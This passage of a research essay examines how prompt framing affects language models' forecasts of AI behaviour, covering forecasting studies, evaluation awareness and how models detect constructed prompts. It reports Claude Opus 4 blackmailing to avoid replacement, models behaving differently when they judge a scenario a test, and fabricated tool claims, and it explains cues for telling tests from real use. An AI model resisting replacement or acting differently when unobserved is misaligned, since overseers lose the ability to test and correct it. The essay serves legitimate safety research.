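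When Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment in May 2024, GPT-4's training data covered the ceremony. The direct prompt still produced *CODA* in only 2% of trials, while the story prompt produced it every time. If a direct question fails to bring out a fact the model has probably learned, it is a poor test of the model's ability to forecast. Pham and Cunningham speculate that stories may help in some other way.

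Unlike the direct prompt, the scene also contains what amounts to an outcome field, because a presenter who opens the envelope has to read out one name. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for outcome fields than for stories.

### Larger tests of prompt wording

Stories lost their advantage in a larger test with newer models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024. Lu gave twelve models the same news summaries with two kinds of prompt. In the direct prompt, Lu told the model that it was an expert forecaster and asked it to weigh the relevant factors, give a range and then give a single probability. In the story prompt, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss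 the question.

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the story. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. These models rarely refused a direct question, so the result fits the idea that the earlier stories worked mainly by avoiding refusals.

In some of Lu's early scripts, though, the two experts sighed over a prediction they had got wrong, so Lu added strong wording to say that they never get things wrong. A character who is never wrong has little reason to give a probability like 60%. The experiment therefore partly compares a careful question with an overconfident story, and a story about a cautious forecaster might have done better.

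Audits and datasets encourage a model to think about frequencies. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested instructions that do this explicitly. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions whose answers became known in December 2024. These are some of the results from their main analysis:

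| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Asks in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Asks for the historical frequency first | −0.011 |
| Asks for a simulated dialogue | +0.009 |
| Asks for Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Asks the model to propose, evaluate and select a forecast | +0.033 |

Only the last two differed reliably from the plain request. In a simpler analysis, the two frequency prompts helped, but their advantage did not recur in a second study that combined prompts and added two models. In that study, a prompt with both frequency instructions gave an average forecast of 38%, compared with 45% for the plain request in the first study. Its Brier score improved by only 0.004, far too small a change to distinguish from chance.

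Bayes' rule is useful to a person designing a documentary frame, but telling the model to use it seems to be a mistake. Forecasts made with that instruction were less accurate than those from the plain request. They were also more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.

A prompt can also state the frequency itself. When Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this in *OptimismBench*, every model repeated the stated rate. As with invented rows in a dataset, such a forecast is only as accurate as the number the prompt's author supplied. When no rate was stated, switching one sentence of context between favourable and unfavourable moved the average estimate by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one scenario, for example, the sentence said that a startup's founder had either ten years of industry experience or no experience of startups.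 Some movement is justified, since experience is evidence, but the scenarios have no outcomes from which to judge how much.

For their main measure, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but for 14 of 16 models the total was 4 to 17 points too high. The paper calls this optimism, though a model that gave 60% to both outcomes would also count as optimistic by this measure. The excess could equally mean that models overrate whichever outcome the question names. The paper's breakdown of the total into its two halves can distinguish these explanations. If models do overrate the named outcome, a column headed "interfered" would raise the predicted rate of interference, and one headed "completed normally" would lower it. A user can check for this by asking both ways and seeing whether the answers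 add up to 100%.

Post-training raised this total by 15 to 41 points in four pairs of Llama models and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in five pairs of Qwen models, so base models are not a neutral reference here.

### Forecasts from genuine conversations

None of these forecasting questions were about how AI systems behave. The best outcome data on that come from an OpenAI study that used real records as prompts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was their forecast. After the release, they used the same grading model to measure the real rate. The study covered about 1.3 million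 conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

In this study, the model acts instead of predicting what another system will do. The study can therefore show whether genuine records lead to realistic behavior, but not whether a log leads to more accurate predictions than a story.

Over 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. These are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

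| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about what tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Facts that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

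The forecast correctly predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, but it was off by a factor of 21 on the calculator trick. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less from using older conversations. The researchers mainly blame a sampling system that differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. A documentary frame could fail similarly if it looks like a record but leaves out whatever triggers the behaviour.

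Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The forecasts had a lower log loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average log loss was slightly higher, so the hypothesis failed. Their log loss was 0.00097 lower on false claims about tools, but 0.00100 higher on fabricated facts and 0.00057 higher on the calculator trick. The forecasts were more useful where behaviour had changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

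Its advantage over OpenAI's usual tests is clearer. Those tests use conversations selected because earlier models misbehaved in them, which inflates the rates. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of the selected cases, about 150 times its rate of 0.039% in ordinary replies. Williams and colleagues rescaled the rates from the selected cases using earlier releases, but ordinary conversations still gave the better forecast in six of nine categories. They don't count this as a confirmed prediction because they corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

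Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Because the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, the old chats could still separate common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents and tools, which rarely appear in those chats. This gap is important because most of the dramatic predictions about AI concern agents.

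Williams and colleagues also tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with another model standing in for the tools. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. The researchers also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no outcomes to compare them with.

### An experiment that could decide it

Nobody appears to have tested whether documentary frames predict AI behaviour more accurately than narrative ones. Lu's questions weren't about AI behaviour, OpenAI's study didn't include stories, and Keavney's proposed experiment would count predicted misconduct without comparing it to real misconduct. Such a test looks feasible.

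Testing this would require outcomes that the predictor can't have read. A team could run several agents on a few hundred varied tasks after the predictor's training data ends, and keep the results private until the forecasts are in. Software would log every run and check each one for the same kinds of misconduct, such as changing files outside the agent's folder or switching off a check. It should also record ordinary outcomes, such as whether the agent ran out of time. If a documentary frame improved forecasts of misconduct but not of time-outs, that would suggest it was removing something specific to stories about AI.

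For each task, the team would list the facts, including the system, its instructions and its permissions, then write them up as a story, a plain question, a log, an audit record, a dataset row and a technical report. Readers who hadn't seen the list would try to reconstruct it from each version, and the team would drop any task where the versions gave different facts. No version would include the results of neighbouring cases.

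Every version should end in a field that takes 0 or 1. In the story, a character can fill in a form that has this field. If the versions end differently, one format might score better because it gets an answer more easily, as the Oscar scenes probably did. In half of the prompts, 1 should mean that the agent misbehaved, and in the other half that it didn't.

The predictors should be a base model and a chat-trained version of the same model. The team should run the chat-trained one with and without its chat template, because the template made a large difference in Šekrst's experiments.

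The main score would be the average log loss, and each frame would have to beat the rate from a previous model's runs. A second comparison would test whether the log format makes forecasts better informed or only lowers them. The team would use half of the tasks to measure how much too high the story's log-odds are on average, then subtract that amount from the story's forecasts for the other half. If the corrected forecasts did as well as the log's, the log format would only have lowered the numbers, which anyone could do by hand. If the log's forecasts were still better, the format would have helped the model tell risky cases from safe ones.

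The rarer the misconduct, the more runs are needed to compare two forecasts. If the true rate is 8%, about 270 independent runs would give an 80% chance of showing that a forecast of 8% has a lower log loss than a forecast of 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, showing that a forecast of 0.1% beats one of 0.01% would take around 20,000 runs. A small experiment could therefore show that a frame produces forecasts that are much too high, but would probably fail to detect forecasts that are much too low.

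A cheaper first test could use the rates that OpenAI has already published. Researchers could take a model trained before those rates were published and give it a description of each kind of misbehaviour and the rate for GPT-5.4's predecessor, either in a story or in a table row. The model would then forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Twenty categories are too few to settle the question, but they might show whether the full experiment is worth paying for.

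## How can a predictor tell that the document was made up?

The team running that experiment would have to write its own logs and audit records. These would be constructed prompts, meaning documents written to query a model rather than to get work done. A capable predictor may detect this. If it does, its forecast will depend partly on how it predicts constructed documents will continue, however well the author has copied the format of a record.

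### Clues in a log

Here is a careless version of the telecoms company's log:

```
2027-03-14 15:00:00 INFO support-agent v3.8 running at Norvane Telecom
2027-03-14 16:00:00 INFO CHG-2207 approved: v4.0 replaces v3.8 on Friday 18:00
2027-03-14 16:30:00 INFO v4.0 validated, ensuring a smooth and seamless transition
2027-03-14 17:00:00 INFO support-agent v3.8 opened CTO mailbox, 1 message marked private
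2027-03-14 17:30:00 INFO on-call engineer unavailable until 19:00
2027-03-14 18:00:00 INFO CHG-2270 started
2027-03-14 18:04:37
```

Every complete line in the log is about the old system, its replacement or something the old system could use to interfere. The log in the earlier section at least recorded queue lengths and resolved cases, and a real log would also be full of password resets and slow database queries. If one line in ten of a genuine log were about a given change, the chance of six such lines in a row would be about one in a million. A genuine log could also look like this if engineers had filtered it. But they mostly filter logs after something has gone wrong, so even a predictor that treated the log as genuine would have some reason to predict trouble.

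The log also contains mistakes. CHG-2207 later appears as CHG-2270. The replacement is due on Friday but starts on 14 March 2027, a Sunday. Every entry falls exactly on the hour or half-hour, whereas the hourly lines in the earlier log came a few seconds late, as they would from a real scheduler.

Several documents about the same event give an author more details to keep consistent. In the earlier log, the system resolves about 205 cases an hour, and its row in the dataset shows 1,632 tickets on its last day. Those figures agree if the system runs eight hours a day, but a system that runs 24 hours a day should have handled about three times as many tickets.

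The private message and the absent engineer are conveniently placed, like the affair in the blackmail test. Either could appear in a genuine log, but it would be odd to find both in the last hour before a replacement.

Norvane Telecom doesn't exist, but this is a weak clue because most small firms leave little trace in training data, and people often change the names in real records before sharing them. The clue would be stronger if the firm in the log had ten million customers. The phrase "smooth and seamless transition" sounds like a chatbot's writing, though a press office might also have written it.

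A document dated 2027 should look suspicious to a model trained in 2026 only if the model treats all text as coming from its training period. Its training data contains nothing that late, but the genuine documents it is given in 2027 can have the same date.

A telecoms company's internal logs also rarely reach the public web. Those that do often appear in bug reports and requests for help, where people paste a log because it shows a fault. A predictor trained on public text might therefore give even a flawless log a low probability of being genuine, or treat it as part of a bug report and predict an error on the next line.

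The log stops in the middle of a line, just before the answer, but a base model can't use this as evidence that the log was made up, because every document it saw in training was unfinished at the point of prediction. The break is evidence in a chat window, where the marker that closes the user's turn follows the half-finished line. People seldom send a message that breaks off there unless they want the model to continue it.

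### How weak clues add up

Bayes' rule, which gave the effect of a log format earlier, can also combine several clues. Each independent clue multiplies the odds that a text is constructed by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the clue is in a constructed text than in a genuine one. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 50, and a predictor finds four independent clues that are each four times likelier in constructed text (all these numbers are illustrative):

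| Clues found | Odds that the text is constructed | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 to 50 | 7% |
| 2 | 16 to 50 | 24% |
| 3 | 64 to 50 | 56% |
| 4 | 256 to 50 | 84% |

An author who checks the clues one at a time could reasonably judge each of them harmless and leave all four in.

Clues that tend to occur together add less than this, as the change numbers did in the earlier source calculation. If all four clues always appeared together, in both genuine and constructed texts, they would count as one clue and the probability would be 7%. If the first clue had a ratio of 4 and each of the others multiplied the odds by only 1.5, the probability would be about 21%.

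Dependence between clues can also make the evidence stronger. Suppose a convenient secret and an absent engineer each appear in 40% of constructed logs and 10% of genuine ones. If the two occur independently in both kinds of log, finding both multiplies the odds that the log was constructed by 16. But an author building a plot may always include both or neither. The pair then appears in 40% of constructed logs and still only 1% of genuine ones, so finding both multiplies the odds by 40. With two other independent clues, the probability that the log was constructed rises to 93%.

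A missing clue is also evidence. With the same 40% and 10%, each missing clue multiplies the odds by two thirds. If all four are missing, the probability that the log was made up falls from 2% to about 0.4%. So removing clues helps, at least against a predictor that has learned no others.

The prior odds matter as much as the clues. If the prior odds that the document was made up are 1 to 5,000, the four clues raise the probability to only 5%, but if they are 1 to 5, the clues raise it to 98%. The prior should rise as more prompts and model outputs get into training data. It may be close to certainty for a chat-trained model that reads the log inside its chat template, since practically everything the model saw in that format was a prompt.

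Real models don't seem to handle prior odds this neatly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six small base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. Raising the share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. In the base models, it multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4 on average. In five of the six post-trained models the factor was at least 39, and in one it was around 56,000. Post-trained models give more extreme odds in general, which explains part of the difference, and the size of the effect also depended on the wording in the models that Laubrock retested. Still, a user can't assume that a model starts from sensible prior odds, even if the prompt supplies them.

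### Checking and faking

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that spotting a fake is probably easier than producing one, because some things are much easier to check than to make. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unpublished primes. Someone faking a newspaper article from 2040 that reports the two primes has no way to work them out and would have to invent them, but anyone can quickly multiply the printed numbers and see that the result is wrong.

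Ordinary documents contain simpler versions of this. Dates have to match weekdays, totals have to match their parts, and a change number has to stay the same from one line to the next. A checker needs to find only one error, so the author has to get every detail right. If a record has 30 such details and its author gets each one right 95% of the time, all 30 will be right in only about 21% of records.

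This advantage disappears if the predictor can't carry out the check. A computer can easily multiply two primes of about 300 digits each, but a language model can't easily do so while only predicting the next token. The same goes for verifying the cryptographic checksums in some logs.

The predictor also needs something to check the document against. Anyone can write "queue=38", and a reader could not show that it was false without another record from that support desk.

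*Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that for some kinds of problem, generating may be easier than checking. This can happen when the author knows something the reader doesn't. Someone who picks two large primes can write down their product at once, but a reader who sees only the product can't recover them. The nearest equivalent for a made-up document is to take a genuine log and change the names, which takes minutes and keeps almost everything a reader could check consistent.

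### Fiction, prompt or AI

When a document looks suspect, a predictor may put probability on its being fiction, a prompt that someone wrote to get an answer from a model, or the work of an AI. Any of these can be true without the others. A short story in the form of a log is fiction but not a prompt, a sober audit record that a researcher wrote to query a model is a prompt but not a story, and a chatbot's summary of a real outage is AI-written but neither fiction nor a prompt.

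The main historical evidence on detecting fiction is the newspaper test from *Conditioning Predictive Models*. text-davinci-002 often rejected articles dated after 2022, but it missed much stronger clues. It accepted an article about snow in New York dated July, and one about the Democrats' success in the midterms dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms. Snow in New York in July is close to impossible, whereas a late date only means that the article is newer than the training data.

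The test has several weaknesses. Hubinger and colleagues describe the pattern but give no counts, and an "inauthentic" article could be fiction, a forgery or a prompt. The model had also been trained to follow instructions. No comparable test seems to exist for a base model, although base models do continue an obvious novel as a novel. It is still unknown whether a base model treats a matter-of-fact log with the wrong date as fiction.

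### Telling tests from real use

There is far more evidence on whether models recognise constructed prompts. Most of it concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. A test is only one kind of constructed prompt, so these results don't carry over exactly to prompts written as logs, records or reports.

Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real sessions in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources were tests. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

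Li and colleagues collected 746 newer transcripts and showed them to 12 models, choosing a set of questions for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83. The transcripts and questions differ from those in the 2025 study, so the difference between that study's 0.83 and the new 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress.

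Even with an AUROC of 0.89, a model's flag is not decisive when constructed texts are rare. If the model's ratings of tests and of real sessions follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced cut-off catches about 81% of the tests and wrongly flags 19% of the real sessions. A flag is about four times as likely on a test as on a real session, so it is about as strong as a single clue in the earlier table. If the prior odds of a test are 1 to 50, a flag raises the probability to about 8%.

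The wording of the question also changes the answer. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks. It classed at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where they came from. Those answers are compatible, because a task can be realistic work and still come from a benchmark. A predictor could similarly treat a log as an accurate picture of a support desk while inferring that someone had put it in a prompt.

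The style of the assistant's messages also had a measurable effect. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, six models judged how test-like real coding sessions seemed, where the assistant in each session was one of the six. All six judged sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like, with an average gap of 0.155 from the other sessions on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the style of the assistant's messages rather than to the users' tasks. The difference remained when the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages in each session.

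Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted, because the question itself brings up testing. They also assume that the models' answers are honest, which nobody has checked.

A realistic format can remove much of the evidence that a document was made up. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and software that the tested model interacts with. The basic version often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake tool output. The team studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends in ordinary use, and rebuilt its tools for their simulation. They then summarised real coding sessions by AISI staff, had the simulation replay the same tasks, and showed Claude models one real and one simulated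 session at a time.

The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, and most of the models did worse than chance. But when the simulated task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model found the simulated sessions more test-like than the real ones. The models often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The simulated tools were the same, so the difference came from the subject. AISI staff are not typical users, but the result suggests a problem for documentary frames about AI misconduct. If a log is about whether an AI will resist its replacement, an author can fix the timestamps, but the subject will still be typical of a safety test.

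Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In the research-sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 27% when it didn't. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the figures were 17% and 13%. A mention doesn't show that the model believed it was in a test, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

All of these models had post-training. The best evidence on base models comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026). They used linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes internally. To find the weights, they compared a model's internal activity on 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt was about talking to a real user and the other was about talking to an AI evaluator. Then they checked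 whether the same weights separated real chats from questions in an honesty test.

The weights separated real chats from honesty questions in all six post-trained models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. They also did so in the base versions of the two Olmo 3 models, and the separation became clearer after the first stage of post-training. Choosing the best of dozens of layers makes the result look stronger, and at several layers the Olmo scores fell below chance. Real chats and honesty questions also differ in topic and style, but the weights came from prompts that differed in who was talking to the model, so topic alone is an unlikely explanation. This is decent evidence that base models form something like the distinction between a test and real use.

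Very little evaluation awareness shows up in the text. Another model checked the Olmo models' output for any sign of it and found one in less than 1% of the base models' continuations, compared with 2.5% to 6.1% after post-training. Across all six main models, the prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign. A plain, unsuspicious continuation therefore doesn't show that the model took the document for genuine.

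### Recognising an AI's writing

*Conditioning Predictive Models* has an early anecdote about AI authorship. Given the heading "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a bland essay about jobs and misuse that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When "This article was written by" came directly after the heading, it filled in "Sophia" instead, which may also refer to an AI, since a well-known robot has that name. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified its own essay as typical AI output, or that articles ending with such a line mostly have AI authors. They got different outputs when they tried again later, and the model's instruction training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

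A document's quality can also be a clue. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but in 2022 a strong enough game had to come from a computer. Similarly, a flawless 60-page audit of a small support desk might look more like a model's work than an auditor's.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that a chat-trained model could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing, but its base model couldn't. They present evidence that the chat model learned this from experience with its own outputs during post-training. They also found a direction in its internal activity that they could use to make the model say it had or hadn't written a text.

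Laubrock's results are more complicated. The human-written texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each matched with AI versions. Laubrock compared linear probes with the models' own answers to the question of who had written the text. Converted to AUROC, the results were as follows:

| Texts | Probes (median) | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
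| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short chat messages | 0.83 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper segments | 0.97 | 0.40–0.66 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbook summaries | over 0.99 | 0.47–0.88 | 0.36–0.68 |

Probes found the information needed to spot the AI texts inside the models, but the models' answers mostly didn't reflect this information or pointed the wrong way. On the chat messages, none of the base models reached 0.5. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better. The probes show that the texts differ and that the differences survive inside the model, but they don't show that the model had classified any text as AI-written.

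"Machine-written style" also turned out to be several different clues. A probe that had learned to recognise AI newspaper articles tended to label students' chat messages as AI and AI chat messages as human. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and difficult sentences in the chat messages as signs of AI, although the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. If models apply the same stereotype to records, they could mistake a formal audit by a human for AI text and a chatty AI-written ticket for human text.

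Larger models have some of the same difficulty. In a pilot study, Laubrock gave the chat messages to four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI versions. With every prompt wording, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. But the confidence ratings from Opus 4.6 separated the human messages from the AI ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Human readers scored 0.82 in another experiment with these messages. The ratings from Opus 4.6 apparently contained useful information, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high. Asking a model whether an AI wrote a log is therefore a poor way to test a documentary frame. It would be better to compare the model's confidence that an AI wrote the log with its confidence that an AI wrote genuine logs.

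A small amount of training can change how a model uses the evidence. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a base model's fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on the chat messages.

### Facts that don't fit

A constructed document may also contain false statements, such as a reference to a firm or a policy that doesn't exist. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested whether a model treats implanted falsehoods like things it learned in ordinary training. They compared several ways of getting a chat-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B, to accept 24 false claims. One was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible. Another was fine-tuning on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook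 passages, that all treated a given claim as true.

The prompt is the closer comparison for a documentary frame. With the prompt, the model used most of the false claims when it wrote code or made estimates, but it often dropped them when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them. Its internal activity also differed between the false claims and genuine knowledge. A model can therefore use a document's premises without treating them as true. If that holds for forecasts, a convincing log might change the model's answer without changing what it has learned about how often such systems rebel.

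Fine-tuning on synthetic documents worked better. Although a language model had written every document, the fine-tuned models represented many of the false claims internally much as they represented genuine knowledge, and maintained them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, remained distinguishable inside the models and were easier to argue them out of. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

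The model most readily accepted claims about events after its training data ended, since nothing in that data contradicted them. Even so, when asked open questions about such events, the original model declined to answer about half the time because they came after its training data, and the fine-tuned model did so about a fifth of the time.

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, whether a model accepted a claim depended more on what the claim contradicted than on the documents being machine-written. If the same holds for prompts, an invented telecoms firm would be a minor problem for a documentary frame, and a support agent that reads the chief technology officer's private mail without anyone objecting would be a bigger one. But the experiments didn't ask the model to judge whether the documents were genuine, and fine-tuning on thousands of documents is very different from reading a single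 log in a prompt.

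## What happens when the predictor suspects, and what can be done?

A predictor that recognises a prompt as constructed still has to give probabilities for the next piece of text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways it might do so. It could predict what would follow if the record were real (a conditional reading), or what the person who composed the prompt would have written next (an author reading).

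### Two readings of one log

The telecoms company's log ends at 18:04:37, a few minutes after the replacement of support-agent v3.8 began. Under the conditional reading, the next word depends on how such replacements usually turn out, so it is almost certainly INFO.

Under the author reading, the prediction depends on why somebody typed the log or dataset, not on how often real systems interfere. An author who was still setting the scene might add a line about the old system's access rights. In a file of test prompts, the log would end there and another prompt would begin. Someone who invented a log about an AI's replacement may well have wanted something to happen, in which case the next word is WARN. The dataset version has the same problem, because an author who has typed three rows ending in 0 has some reason to end the fourth in 1.

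Let s be the probability that the prompt is constructed, and a the weight that the model then gives to the author reading. Let r be the rate of interference in real cases, and w the rate at which authors write it in. Then, ignoring anything the clues reveal about the case itself,

P(interference) = (1 − s·a) · r + s·a · w

Suppose r is 0.1% and w is 30%. The next table uses two values of s from the previous section: 84% for a log with four clues and 2% for a log before the model has found any.

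| Probability that the log is constructed | Weight on the author reading | Predicted interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 100% | 25% |
| 84% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 84% | 0% | 0.1% |

Detection alone doesn't ruin a prediction. With the conditional reading, the forecast is right even when the log contains all four clues. The author reading gives a forecast seven times too high, and removing the clues doesn't fix it. An engineer who knows that a log comes from a training exercise can still say what a real server would probably do next.

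### Which reading will a model use?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a question about how the model represents its "camera", the process that turns events into training data. A model might have learned that its data come from one specific process, such as scraping web pages over a certain period. A typed prompt isn't part of that process, so the model can only predict how a web page with the same opening would continue. Another model might have learned to continue any text that resembles its training data, including prompts. This model is more likely to continue the text as a longer prompt.

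The specific camera doesn't fully remove the problem, because people publish prompts. If the telecoms log is most likely to appear online in a database of test prompts, an accurate prediction of the internet will continue that database. The paper suggests adding something to the prompt that rules this out, or removing prompts from the training data. Removing them must be getting harder as people post more of their conversations with chatbots.

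Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to have to solve this problem whether or not they care about safety, because a model that extends a question instead of answering it has little commercial use. Chat training seems to have removed the most literal form of the problem, but a weaker form could survive, in which the model gives the author the answer they seem to want.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by strengthening chosen features of its internal activity during generation. Strengthening features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also appeared better at detecting signs of a test. These results are some evidence of a link between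 sycophancy and recognising tests, but they don't show that a sycophantic model would change its forecast of what another system will do.

### Text that seems to come from an AI

When a model writes a log line by line, each line becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If the model treats the log as its own output, any forecast it makes will be correct. If it gives interference a probability of 50%, it will write interference half the time, so the forecast is accurate, but 0.1% or 99% would have been just as accurate. The number no longer has to depend on how often interference happens at real support desks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that it would be very hard to guarantee anything about what a model does in this situation.

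The conditional reading would solve this too, if the model learned to continue any text as though it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. Looking at only one outcome field also avoids most of the problem.

Text by another AI is harder to deal with, because a chatbot might have written the log even under the conditional reading, in which the log really did appear on the internet. A good prediction would then include whatever chatbots tend to put in such logs. The paper focuses on the risk from much more ambitious prompts. Suppose a user conditions on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing next year. Human researchers are unlikely to produce one so soon, so the model may put much of its probability on a deceptive AI having written the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The model's imitation of such an AI could be dangerous even if the model is no more capable than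 a person.

That worry hardly applies to a Friday changeover, because people and ordinary software produce such records every day. But a carelessly chosen record can still have an AI author. If the support agent writes its own log entries, the model has to predict what an AI would report about itself, including what it would leave out. It is safer to use a field that a separate program or a human reviewer fills in.

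### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The experiments on this use chat-trained models that act in a scenario, so they are indirect evidence about forecasts. In one version of the blackmail test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 samples, the model called the scenario real in 21.4% and an evaluation in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it called the scenario real and in 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation.

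All 500 samples had the same instructions and emails, so differences in the scenario can't explain the gap. Still, the verdict may not have caused the behaviour. Reasoning that dwells on how convenient the affair is could lead both to the verdict "evaluation" and to more careful thought about blackmail. Reasoning already heading towards blackmail might also settle on "real" because a threat makes little sense otherwise. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action. To show that the verdict affects the behaviour, an experimenter would have to set the model's belief instead of relying on its written verdict.

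Anthropic added the notice deliberately, and its effect looks large. The percentages work out to about 80 cases of blackmail among the samples with a verdict. Even if every sample without a verdict also contained blackmail, the overall rate would be only 30%. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of samples when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless prompted to consider whether it is. However, the notice also told the model to stop and deliberate, which could lower the rate on its own.

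*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. In almost all of the models tested this way, the sentence greatly reduced the bias and made the models mention testing more often. The paper takes this as evidence that hidden awareness of a test hadn't caused the bias, because if it had, the added sentence should have made no difference.

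Small differences in wording can affect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a particular marker when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling it that the scenario was a deployment had a much weaker effect, probably because a deployed model can also be under evaluation. A "production log" heading on a documentary frame is the weaker kind of statement.

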